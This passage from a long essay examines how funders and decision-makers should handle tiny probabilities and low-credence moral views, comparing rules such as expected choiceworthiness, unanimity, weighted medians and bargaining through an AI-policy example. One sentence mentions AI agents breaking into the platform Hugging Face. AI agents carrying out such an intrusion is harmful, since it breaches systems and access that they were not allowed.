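| Claimed advantage | Standard error, in factors of ten | Median after combining | Mean after combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 5 | 2.4 | 31 |
| 10¹⁰ | 2 | 100 | about 830 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 | 100,000 | about 380,000 |
| 10⁵² | 5 | 100 | about 1,300 |

The reliability of the calculation matters far more here than the size of the claim, but larger claims still raise the median without limit. The claim has 42 more zeros in the last row than in the first, and the median is about 40 times higher. If the error stays at 5, every further 26 zeros in the claim add one zero to the median.

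Karnofsky uses this kind of reasoning against an argument that he believes some people have made. In this argument, a charity might save 10⁵⁰ lives, and a donor feels too unsure to give this a probability below one in a million, so the donation is worth 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. The donor goes from confusion to certainty about something astonishing. Karnofsky thinks a calculation that uncertain should hardly change what the donor already thought about giving to charities. He would still take some extreme long shots if he could trust the numbers. He says he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N probability of saving N lives, however astronomically large N is, but would refuse to pay a stranger who merely claims to offer it.

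The shrinkage also depends on a prior with thin tails. Under the funder's prior, the probability that a project is ten billion times as good as the typical one is below 10⁻²³. Suppose she is less sure and allows a one-in-a-million chance that a project belongs to a rare class that is ten billion times as good. The same calculation then raises that chance to about seven in a million. The median is still 2.4, but the mean rises from 31 to about 70,000. Nobody has a record of past projects long enough to rule out exceptions that rare, so choosing between the two means is a matter of judgement.

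Karnofsky's worked example ran into this difficulty. It used distributions with very fat tails and reported their medians. In a comment on the GiveWell post, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that readers would mistake the medians for expected values. Karnofsky replied that the means followed the same pattern but were much higher, so that the expected value was very high even in the pessimistic models. A funder who went by medians would be ignoring improbable gains as a matter of policy, and human error alone does not justify that.

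The formula has a further problem when the models are moral views. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, tested it on two models, one with an estimate of 1,000 and an error of 10, the other with an estimate of 10,000 and an error of 100. The formula gives about 1,089, which Beckstead found hard to accept because under the second model the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. He suggested weighting each estimate by the probability that its model is right, which gives 5,500 if the two are equally likely. Karnofsky replied that he meant different ways of looking at the same question, but agreed that Beckstead's method would be right for mutually exclusive models.

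Rival moral views usually exclude each other. If the minister is unsure whether a digital mind matters as much as a person, she doesn't have two noisy measurements of one quantity. Karnofsky concedes that she should then weight each view by her credence in it, which is what she did when the 0.001 view won. Bayesian shrinkage can still reduce the factual estimates that each view relies on, such as the number of future minds or the effect of a pause on risk, but it gives her no reason to count moral views and wait for them to agree.

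### Planning for one's own mistakes

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to decide now how he will answer the next mugger, while he can still allow for the mistakes he will make in a dark alley.

In their first model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest and the other half 10⁻²⁰. Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random, so whatever he guesses, he should plan with the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The wallet is worth one happy day, and the mugger always promises enough happy days to make the deal look worth 1.5 days. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are worth 0.75 of a day at the average probability, and Pascal should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, worth about 7,500, and he should accept.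 He should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Arnauld grants that this is bizarre, but a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

They then try a model in which Pascal is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The true probabilities centre on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his errors have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Arnauld calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, enough for him to refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. That factor looks too large, because although the median falls to less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, the mean, which an expected-value maximiser needs, is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², more than twice the original estimate.

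Any discount for human error is finite, so some prize will always be large enough to overcome it. Arnauld distinguishes a theoretical problem from a practical one. In theory, allowing for mistakes changes how large a prize has to be before Pascal should gamble on it, but the theory is still fanatical. In practice, it may do more for donors who are honestly trying to compare bed nets with a speculative machine and who tend to overestimate very small probabilities.

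Human error is a reason for people to lower their estimates of the stakes, but not to ignore the stakes. If a view still far outweighs the others after an honest reduction, the objection from human error does not defeat it.

### How one funder divides its money

Open Philanthropy, which began as GiveWell's research arm, gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, explained its approach in 2021 in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The foundation divided its giving among three worldviews, each a mixture of moral commitments, factual beliefs and habits of work. Giving under the longtermist worldview focused on keeping a vast future possible. Giving under the other two focused on the near term, one on helping people and the other on helping animals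 as well.

Cotra compares following moral arguments to increasingly strange conclusions to riding a "train to crazy town". Longtermists accept the astronomical argument, while people with near-term worldviews get off the train before it. Cotra was more willing to stake everything on that argument before she thought about the later stops, which include arguments that humanity is probably doomed or that we are living in a simulation. Thinking about those stops made her more sympathetic to people who had got off one stop earlier.

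Cotra described three ways to split the money and wanted to use a mixture of them. The first gives everything to the worldview with the most at stake, which would be longtermism on most reasonable ways of comparing them. The second divides the money in proportion to credence in each worldview. The third, which she called fairness agreements, treats the worldviews as people who each receive a third of the money and can make deals before they learn what the world is like. The longtermist might agree to take more money in dangerous worlds and give up most of it in safe ones, such as a world where the biggest threat to humanity is an asteroid with a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting. Cotra suggested using this method for about a quarter of the budget, but she found it hard to decide how much the parties should know when they make the deal. If they made it at the beginning of the universe,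 a longtermist would trade away nearly all influence in smaller universes for influence in the largest possible one.

Cotra also disagreed with the common claim that diminishing returns are enough to make a funder diversify. She thought they explain why longtermists fund both AI safety and biosecurity, but not why a longtermist would ever fund malaria nets, because on that worldview the future is something like 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present.

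Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still divides its money this way. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one. The foundation generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. But its main argument is now incommensurability, the idea that there may be no common scale for comparing the worldviews, which it admits is controversial. It treats protection against human error only as a side benefit, since working from several starting points helps to expose blind spots. Someone who believes that moral views do share a scale would have to reject the foundation's main argument, but could still accept Karnofsky's.

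AI has meanwhile come to receive a much larger share of Coefficient Giving's budget. The foundation's commitments to AI safety grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to give away about $2 billion in total that year, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). It also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, so the growth in AI funding has not displaced global health.

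In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the foundation's AI grants go to work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". The foundation is screening grants against different forecasts here, such as whether powerful AI arrives soon or late. It doesn't screen AI grants by whether they look good to someone who cares only about animals, and it would have to drop much of its work if it did. Instead, it divides its funding among views it has already judged credible and excludes some others altogether. When Cotra described the process, the view that charity starts at home got no share.

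### A proportional share for every credible view

In *The train to crazy town*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) defends limiting the influence of any one view as the right policy for anyone who reasons imperfectly. Chappell wants to avoid both accepting every argument one can't refute, which would mean doing whatever the cleverest person in the room says, and dismissing whatever sounds strange, as most people once dismissed the case against slavery. Chappell proposes dividing resources among imagined subagents, each acting for one credible worldview, roughly in proportion to how credible those worldviews are.

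Suppose the minister has £1 billion for AI research and divides it among moral views in proportion to her credence in each. A view in which she has a credence of 0.001 gets £1 million. If its supporters raise their estimate of the stakes from a million units to a trillion, it still gets £1 million, so it can't take the other views' shares. Nor can supporters of the other views vote its share down to nothing, so some work on digital minds goes ahead. If she was wrong to take the view seriously, she has lost a thousandth of the budget.

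Chappell adds a second safeguard, which is that speculative reasoning may widen the range of things people protect but should not persuade anyone to gamble with the world's existence or commit violence for the greater good. A person convinced by an argument for doing either is much more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. Both safeguards are practical rules for fallible people, and Chappell does not claim that they would be best for a perfect reasoner.

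The proposal has drawbacks, some of which Chappell acknowledges. How a person divides moral opinion into worldviews is partly arbitrary. Chappell also leaves open whether a view should get a larger share when its stakes are larger, and is not sure there is a good way to allow this without bringing swamping back. If the stakes don't affect the shares at all, the rule goes further than human error justifies, because an error-prone estimate of the stakes is still some evidence about them.

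Giving each view a share also doesn't stop a view from betting on long shots. The longtermist subagent can still spend its whole allocation on a project with a tiny chance of securing an enormous future. Shares also work only for things that can be divided, so the minister can split a research budget this way but not a decision to slow down frontier training.

### Bans, small bets and odd conclusions

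The argument from error gives little support to the strict form of the requirement, which rejects an intervention if any view opposes it. That rule gives even the least reliable view a veto, the most influence a view can have over a project. Karnofsky wanted to limit the influence of uncertain perspectives, whether they favoured or opposed an intervention.

He also recommends some bets on new ideas that are probably flawed, provided the bets help people test and improve the ideas and don't get in the way of more promising ones. He describes the founding of GiveWell as a bet of this kind. But he says that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends has to be. A modest argument would easily justify a grant to study whether AI systems can suffer. A ten-year halt to AI development would need a much more robust case, and breaking into a data centre to rescue the systems would need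 a more robust case than anyone is likely to have. A project's place on this sliding scale depends on how much harm it could do, how hard it would be to reverse, and how many moral views support it.

Limits on odd conclusions also restrict those that are true. Robert Wiblin imagined people who believe that the universe contains only the solar system. They give a space colonisation charity five out of five for potential impact, and it narrowly loses to a rival. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, but the charity still loses because its score is already at the maximum. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures are concentrated in the cases where the most is at stake.

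Karnofsky's answer to critics such as Beckstead makes the rule more sensitive to stakes than it first appears. Under it, extraordinarily uncertain arguments can matter only a little, but moderately certain ones can matter a lot if they concern something very important. He also admitted that he had resisted several ideas he later thought extremely important, including some about global catastrophic risks, because he had underestimated how much work lay behind them.

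AI safety is the obvious example of an odd conclusion that gained support. Berger told Smith that the foundation first took it up as a low-probability bet with a very large outcome, when people found the interest weird. Strict regression to normality would have ruled it out in 2015, but the foundation funded it with a share of its budget. By July 2026 the field was established enough that OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which the foundation had helped to start, to help analyse an attack in which AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face.

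Funding for less established causes has been less secure. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation's main donor, withdrew from a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. A commenter on a forum copy of *An update from Good Ventures* listed digital minds, wild animals and invertebrates among them. Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Still, a small share of the budget protects an unusual cause only while its donors are willing to fund it.

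The success of AI safety also gives only weak support for acting on tiny probabilities. Cotra recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that in 2016 Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That is a serious risk, and ten years of progress in AI could confirm or undermine the forecast. No comparable evidence will arrive for a credence of 10⁻¹⁸ in a galaxy full of digital minds, or for a guess about how distant civilisations make decisions. Those claims may stay just as uncertain, and a cluster thinker would then keep giving them little weight even if they were true.

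## How different screening rules treat an improbable, high-stakes view

A minister who wants to limit any one view's influence still has to choose a rule for doing so. Suppose she is considering a slowdown of frontier training and a grant to speed the arrival of huge digital populations, and she has some credence in each of three views. The present-people view counts only those alive now, and the moderate future view also gives some weight to later generations. The digital-population view gives the most weight to bringing vast numbers of digital minds into existence soon, so this time the improbable view counts against slowing down. The scores are hypothetical and use the same scale for all three views, with doing nothing scoring 0 on each.

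| Proposal | Present-people view (credence 0.6) | Moderate future view (0.399) | Digital-population view (0.001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | +10 | +20 | −1,000,000 | about −986 |
| Grant | −1 | −1 | +1,000,000,000 | about +999,999 |

The digital view contributes −1,000 to the slowdown's total, while the other two views together contribute about +14. If the minister maximises expected choiceworthiness, she rejects a slowdown she is 99.9% confident is right and funds a grant she is 99.9% confident is a small mistake. Her credence in the digital view would have to fall below about 14 in a million for the slowdown to have higher expected choiceworthiness than doing nothing, and below one in a billion for the grant to have lower.

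### Unanimity and the veto

Under strict agreement on sign, the minister adopts a proposal only if no view scores it below doing nothing. The grant fails, as the rule's supporters would hope. But the slowdown also fails, because it scores below doing nothing on a view to which she gives a credence of only one in a thousand.

This veto doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. The slowdown would still fail if its score on the digital view were −0.01 and her credence in that view were 10⁻³⁰. An objection that slight would barely change the slowdown's expected choiceworthiness. Strict unanimity therefore lets improbable views block the slowdown even when the stakes are small, whereas they could otherwise do so only if their stakes were enormous.

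The veto also protects whatever policy is already in force. If the slowdown had begun last year, a proposal to end it would score −10, −20 and +1,000,000, and would fail the same test. The veto blocks more proposals as the minister considers more views. If each of 20 views had an independent 10% chance of counting against a typical policy, about 12% of policies would pass. With 50 views, about 0.5% would.

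She cannot remove the veto by giving the digital view a credence of zero. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues consider and reject this move for absolutist views, on which some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. A credence of zero is usually understood to mean certainty that no evidence could ever change one's mind. But they can easily imagine evidence that could change theirs, such as all their intellectual peers coming to accept absolutism after long reflection.

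One clear advantage of sign tests is that amplifying a view does not increase its influence. Multiplying all of a view's scores by a trillion leaves their signs unchanged, so an amplified present-people view counts for and against the same proposals as the original.

### A minimum credence

An obvious fix is to ignore views with a credence below some minimum, say 1%, and require unanimity among the rest. The slowdown now passes and the grant fails. But excluding the digital view is enough to produce this result. Maximising expected choiceworthiness over the other two views gives the slowdown about +14 and the grant −1, so the minister would reach the same verdict without requiring unanimity.

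A minimum credence is small-probability discounting applied to moral views. The minister treats a 0.001 chance that a view is true as zero, just as she might with a 0.001 chance of a flood, so the general objections to thresholds apply here too. If she reads a persuasive book and her credence in the digital view rises to 0.02, with 0.59 and 0.39 in the others, that view meets the minimum and regains its veto.

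The effect of a credence threshold also depends on how the minister divides moral views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If the utilitarian credence is split evenly among ten slightly different versions, each has 9%, and egoism becomes the person's favourite theory. They use this example to argue against following one's favourite theory, but minimum credences have the same weakness. If the minister split her 2% credence in the digital view evenly among three versions that disagree about which minds are conscious, each would fall below 1%, and the slowdown would pass again. Splitting the present-people view into a hundred versions of 0.59% each would exclude the view she finds most plausible.

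Another possible entry test depends on what the decision-maker knows rather than how confident she is. Some philosophers hold that people may ignore whatever they know to be false when making a decision, even if they still give it some credence. Pascal may therefore ignore the mugger because he knows that the mugger has no magical powers. Baker doubts that anyone knows enough about morality for this to work, since nobody knows that absolutism or longtermism is false.

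Baker's argument about amplified views assumes, plausibly, that knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone who glances at a hall containing exactly fifty people and judges that it holds at least fifty does not know this, because they would probably have judged the same with forty-nine. Similarly, suppose a moral view becomes fanatical once its stakes are multiplied by k. Someone who rejects the k-fold version as fanatical would probably also have rejected a version with a slightly smaller multiplier, which is not fanatical, so their reason is too unreliable to count as knowledge. The argument shows at most that people cannot know exactly where the line falls. They may still know that some version far beyond it is false. On that question, Baker relies on the other point, that a view and its amplifications give the same verdicts and explanations.

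### Majorities, medians and trimmed means

The minister can avoid most of the problems with counting views by adding up her credence in the views on each side. Under a credence majority, she adopts a proposal if her credence in the views that favour it totals more than half. The total is 0.999 for the slowdown and 0.001 for the grant. Splitting a view into versions makes no difference as long as the versions agree about the proposal.

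*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines two rules that also use the scores. To find a proposal's weighted median, the minister orders its scores from lowest to highest and takes the one with no more than half of her credence on either side. The slowdown's scores are −1,000,000, +10 and +20, so its median is +10. The grant's median is −1.

The trimmed mean removes extreme scores before averaging. For a trim of k, the minister removes whole views, starting with the one that scores the proposal lowest, for as long as their combined credence is at most k. She does the same from the top, then adds up the remaining scores, weighted by credence. She does this separately for each proposal, so a view can drop out of one calculation and remain in another. With a 1% trim, she removes the digital view from the bottom of the slowdown's list and from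 the top of the grant's, which leaves the slowdown with a score of about +14 and the grant with about −1.

Maximin is an older rule that ranks each option by its worst score on any view. The worst scores are −1,000,000 for the slowdown, −1 for the grant and 0 for doing nothing, so under maximin the minister should do nothing. If she had to choose one of the two proposals, maximin would favour the grant, even though two views that together have almost all of her credence rank the slowdown higher.

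| Rule | Choice with 0.001 credence in the digital view | Choice with 0.02 credence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Grant | Grant |
| Unanimity | Neither | Neither |
| Unanimity among views with at least 1% | Slowdown | Neither |
| Credence majority | Slowdown | Slowdown |
| Weighted median | Slowdown | Slowdown |
| Mean with a 1% trim | Slowdown | Grant |
| Maximin | Neither | Neither |

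The ranking under the trimmed mean changes abruptly. When the minister's credence in the digital view is exactly 1%, the slowdown scores about +14, but at 1.01% it scores about −10,000. If the rule removed exactly 1% of credence from each end, instead of whole views, the score would change continuously, but the grant would still overtake the slowdown once her credence exceeded 1% by about 15 billionths.

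The majority and the median are stable here because they give little or no weight to stakes, which makes them unsuitable for other decisions. Suppose a plan for rapid deployment scores +1 on the present-people view and −1,000 on the moderate future view. The present-people view has more than half of the credence, so its score is always the median. The plan therefore goes ahead for a gain of one unit, even though the minister has almost 40% credence that it is a serious wrong. The mean with a 1% trim gives about −398 before any contribution from the digital view, and rejects the plan if that view is neutral or trimmed.

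Newberry and Ord make a similar point with a dinner order. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. The pie is permissible on views with 40% of her credence, the linguine on 50% and the curry on 30%. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. But the only view on which the curry is worse than both other dishes counts only human welfare, and on that view little is at stake in one meal. On other views, ordering the pie or the linguine can mean killing a morally important animal or breaking an absolute ban. Newberry and Ord think that expected choiceworthiness would plausibly recommend the curry, the only dish that avoids both. The case does not involve fanaticism, since the view on which eating clams is wrong has 10% of her credence.

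Szabo and colleagues recognise this drawback of the median and suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise. No amount is clearly best. A 1% trim fails to remove the digital view once that view reaches 2%, while a 10% trim could remove Kira's concern for clams.

### When a low-credence view can dictate the ranking

Szabo and colleagues introduce their rules with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in a burning room behind an open door on the right. Four people may be behind a closed door on the left, but there is a 50% chance that they have already got out. Under a utilitarian theory, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2, because going left saves two people in expectation. Under a theory with an absolute duty to rescue whoever is in immediate danger, left scores −10,000 and right −1,000. The utilitarian theory has a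 credence of 0.99 and the absolutist theory 0.01, where credence represents support in society. Expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. It goes left under both the median and a 10% trim. The example is less clear-cut than it looks, since many people who are not absolutists would also save the person they can see.

To generalise from such cases, Szabo and colleagues call a set of views dominant when two conditions hold. The overall ranking of the options is the same as it would be with those views alone, and it differs from the ranking that the remaining views would give by themselves. They then define a rule as fanatical at level k as follows:

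> Whatever views and options a person starts with, some views with a total credence of at most k would be dominant if added.

A rule that is fanatical at every level between 0 and 0.5, however low, is Pascalian. They prove four results:

- Maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian.
- Maximin is Pascalian.
- A mean with a trim of k is not fanatical at level k or below, but it is fanatical at every level above k.
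- The weighted median is not fanatical at any level.

The proof for expected choiceworthiness constructs the dominant view. Let s be the largest absolute score that any option gets from the existing views combined, so two options can differ by at most 2s. A new view with credence c determines the overall ranking if it separates each option from the next by (2s + 1)/c, because every gap is then 2s + 1 after weighting by c. In the minister's case, the largest combined score without the digital view is about 14. A new view with a credence of 0.001 could therefore produce any ranking with gaps of about 29,000 units. At a credence of one in a billion, the gaps would have to be about 29 billion, which is still less than many estimates of the future population.

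Under maximin, a pessimistic view can dominate even when its stakes are low. A new view determines the choice if it scores every option below the lowest score on any existing view, even if the options differ by only one unit on the new view and its credence is arbitrarily small. By contrast, the billion units in favour of the grant have no effect under maximin.

For the median, the proof starts with one view that holds all the credence. Any views added later have less than half the credence between them, so the original view keeps more than half and its score remains the median for every option. The median is therefore not fanatical as defined, because the definition requires a takeover to be possible from every starting point. A low-credence view can still change the decision when the other views are evenly split. Suppose two views have 0.49 each and score the slowdown +10 and −10. Without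 a third view, the median is 0 and the minister is indifferent. With 0.02 in the digital view, the median is −10 and she carries on at full speed.

Szabo and colleagues describe a similar tie and consider it reasonable for a view with 1% credence to break it. The digital view does decide the strategy in this case, in the sense that removing it would change the choice. But its high stakes give it no extra influence, since the median would still be −10 if the digital score were −11 instead of −1,000,000. Under a median rule, an improbable view can matter only when the others are closely balanced.

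The definition of dominance also leaves out vetoes. When strict unanimity rejects both the slowdown and the grant, the digital view is not dominant, because the grant would go ahead if that view alone decided. A rule could therefore satisfy a ban on dominant low-credence views and still let a low-credence view block almost every policy.

### Giving every view an equal say

Statistical normalisation rescales moral views before averaging them, so that none has larger stakes overall. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) motivates it with a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of their credence to a near-absolutist view, on which a lie is wrong unless it saves at least 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views agree about the value of a life, averaging them without normalisation implies that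 this person should almost never lie, even to save billions. As a remedy, the paper examines a principle of equal say, under which views with equal credence should have equal influence.

One way to give views an equal say is to equalise their distance from a view that is indifferent between all the options. With ordinary straight-line distance, this means equalising the standard deviation of their scores, or equivalently the variance. For the slowdown, the grant and doing nothing, the standard deviation is about 5 on the present-people view, 9.7 on the moderate future view and 472 million on the digital view. After each view's scores are divided by its standard deviation, the slowdown leads the grant by about 2.21 on the present-people view and 2.17 on the moderate future view. The grant's lead on the digital view shrinks from just over a billion to 2.12. Weighted by credence, the first two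 views contribute about 2.195 in favour of the slowdown, and the digital view contributes about 0.002 in favour of the grant. The digital view would need a credence of about 51% to put the grant ahead.

The choice of statistic matters, because an older proposal, equalising the range, can produce a clear case of the fanaticism it is meant to prevent. It gives the best and worst options the same scores on every view. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply it to someone who is 99% sure of a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The remaining 1% goes to an absolutist view with only two levels, permissible and forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save the person's family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. The person should then tell the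 truth, even if their credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

Equalising the variance is still open to Baker's objection that rescaling erases real differences in stakes, so that a creed of taking it easy counts for as much as a demanding duty to relieve famine. If the minister divided both scores on the digital view in her table by a billion, the slowdown would be worse than doing nothing by only 0.001 and the grant better by only 1, but every normalised figure would stay the same. The digital view would have the same influence whether a catastrophe or a mild preference was at stake.

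How damaging this is depends on whether the views really differed in stakes to begin with. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish several uses of normalisation. It can be a way to reach decisions when views have no common scale, and then it erases nothing, because there is no fact about their relative stakes. It can also be a deliberate correction to views that do share a scale, and then Baker's objection applies in full. They themselves mention the reply that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If the minister believes that the digital view really has more at stake, normalising means ignoring that belief.

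The objection is also weaker against a broad method, which equalises each view's average variance over all the decisions a person might face, so a view can still have much more at stake in some decisions than in others. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer this to a narrow method, like the one used in the calculation above, which rescales the views separately for each decision. They prove that every narrow method can produce cycles, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. With only two options, a narrow method is just a credence-weighted majority vote, and majority votes can cycle in this way.

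But this brings back some of the swamping. Suppose the ordinary views have about the same spread of scores in every decision, and the digital view is indifferent except in one decision in a million, which concerns AI. Giving every view the same average variance makes the digital view's variance in that decision a million times an ordinary view's, so its standard deviation is a thousand times larger. With a credence of 0.001, it has as much influence over AI strategy as all the other views combined. A broad method would also be hard to use, as its proponents admit, because the minister would need to know roughly how a proposal compares with every option she might ever face.

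*Moral Uncertainty* offers two further replies for absolutist views, which could extend to other extreme ones. If such a view only ranks options, without implying how much better one is than another, one reply is to combine it with the rest using the Borda rule. For each view, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. The slowdown then scores about +2, doing nothing 0 and the grant about −2. This reply doesn't fit the digital view well, because that view adds up the welfare of digital minds and so implies exactly how much better one option is than another.

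The other reply in *Moral Uncertainty* is that someone unsure how the scales of two views line up should divide their credence between the possibilities. Suppose the minister moves 0.001 of her credence from the ordinary present-people view to a version of it with stakes a hundred million times larger. The slowdown's expected choiceworthiness rises to about 999,000 and the grant's falls to about 900,000. She gets the verdict she wanted, but it now depends on how she divides a few thousandths of her credence among enormous scales.

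### Bargaining between views

A moral parliament replaces averaging with negotiation between imaginary delegates. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. In a parliament of 1,000, the single digital delegate can give the grant a 0.1% chance of winning, however large its score. Delegates may trade votes and propose compromises before the ballot, so a minority that cares strongly about one issue can gain influence on it by giving up influence elsewhere.

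The minister's two proposals could be combined in a deal. If the scores are additive, adopting the slowdown and the grant together gives +9 on the present-people view, +19 on the moderate future view and +999,000,000 on the digital view. The package beats doing nothing on every view, so it passes under strict unanimity, although each proposal fails separately. A civil servant who decides what goes into a single bill could therefore determine what passes. The deal also has a limit that expected choiceworthiness lacks, because the delegates for the present-people view would refuse a grant that lowered their score by more than the 10 units they gain from the slowdown, even if the digital score were a trillion times higher.

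The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on the fallback, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. The Nash solution, a standard method from bargaining theory, chooses the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback, with each gain raised to the power of that party's credence. Multiplying one party's stakes by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the choice does not change. But no party accepts less than the fallback. If the fallback is doing nothing and the grant is unavailable, the digital delegate again has a veto and blocks the slowdown. If the fallback is each view's worst option, the solution is a lottery with a 99.9% chance of the slowdown.

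This may be why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in an early version of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call bargaining only "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism. They tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness overall. Bargaining is more naturally suited to dividing a budget. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, applies it to the practice of splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them.

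### Doubts about the rule itself

The minister may be unsure which of these rules is right. Suppose she has 99% credence in the weighted median, which favours the slowdown by 11 units, and 1% in expected choiceworthiness, which favours the grant by about a million. If she weights each rule's result by her credence in it, the slowdown's advantage is about 11 units and the grant's is about 10,000. The digital view prevails again because of a rule she thinks is almost certainly wrong.

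*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) argues that people who are unsure whether fanaticism is true should still favour tiny chances of infinite value. Take someone who is evenly split on whether value has an upper limit. A prize of ten billion units that pays out only if value is unlimited seems better than a prize of 50,000 units that pays out only if it is limited. But if value is unlimited, a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value is better than the ten billion units, so it also beats the 50,000. A similar argument applies when the person is nearly sure that fanaticism is false. Avoiding the conclusion means denying that "better than" is transitive, or preferring the 50,000 units to the ten billion.

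In a comment on the post, Michael O'Connor objects that rival theories do not share a common unit of value. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument needs only a few comparisons in which one side is clearly better. But these are comparisons between prizes under rival theories of value, and a minister who uses a majority or sign test never makes them. She can protect her rule only by likewise refusing to weigh it against other rules. Baker mentions a position that would allow this, that a person ought to follow the correct decision theory whatever their doubts about it, but leaves others to defend it. This position would be little help to a minister who does not know which rule is correct.

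### Long shots that every view approves

So far the small probability has been the minister's credence in a moral view. Suppose she receives three more proposals. The first would introduce safety standards with modest, reliable benefits. The second would fund research into efficient chips, which has ordinary uses but would also help to support digital minds. The third is a physics project that costs 1 unit and has a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of a discovery worth 10¹⁸ units on every moral view, perhaps because it would allow extremely long and happy lives for people alive now and everyone later. The physics project's expected score is 1,000 − 1 = 999.

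| Proposal | Present-people view (0.6) | Moderate future view (0.399) | Digital-population view (0.001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | +50 | +50 | +50 | 50 |
| Chip research | +1 | +1 | +1,000,000,000 | about 1,000,001 |
| Physics project | +999 | +999 | +999 | 999 |

All three proposals pass strict unanimity and every majority test. Strict unanimity thus admits a physics project that will almost certainly achieve nothing, although it rejected the slowdown, which had 99.9% of the minister's credence behind it.

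If she can fund only one of the options that passed the screen and ranks them by expected choiceworthiness, the chip research comes first. It passed on the ordinary views because of its small everyday benefits, and then ranked first because of the digital view. Using a more cautious rule for the ranking as well as the screen would prevent this. By the weighted median, for instance, the chip research scores only 1 and comes last.

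The median does not screen out the physics project, which now comes first with 999. The project beats the safety standards on every view, so it also wins by majority vote, maximin and the trimmed mean. Removing any one or two views would not change that. Any rule that prefers one option to another whenever all the views do must choose the physics project over the standards. The views agree because each multiplies a tiny factual probability by an enormous value, and no method of combining moral views can correct a step they all share.

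A robustness requirement can reject a project with a tiny chance of success if some view places limited value on that success. If the discovery were worth only 10¹² units on the present-people view, the expected gain would be 0.001 and the project would score −0.999 on that view. Strict unanimity and a credence majority would both reject it. A small side benefit can remove this protection. If the project also trained some scientists, a benefit worth 2 units, its present-people score would rise to +1.001 and it would pass. The larger stakes on the other views could then put it at the top of an expected-value ranking.

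Whether an option passes a screen also depends on the baseline. The positronium research in Wilkinson's example may look slightly good on every view compared with leaving the money in the bank, but compared with preventing a death from malaria, it looks bad on any view that counts only people alive now. A screen that uses doing nothing as its baseline does not account for other uses of the money.

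The minister could also require that a view's approval count only if the proposal has at least a 1% chance of doing some good on that view. This would stop the physics project as long as it had no side benefits. But the requirement is small-probability discounting applied to facts, and it would stop the project even if she held only one moral view. A citizen who followed the same rule would not write to her in support of the slowdown if the letter had less than a 1% chance of making any difference.

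## What proofs show about accepting or refusing long shots

The minister could stop the physics project by refusing to multiply values by probabilities when the probabilities are small enough. Philosophers have proved that both refusing and accepting such long shots have unwelcome consequences. Their proofs are about risky options, but with a small change they also apply to rules for screening moral views.

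### A chain of small trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years with probability 0.999². Every further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

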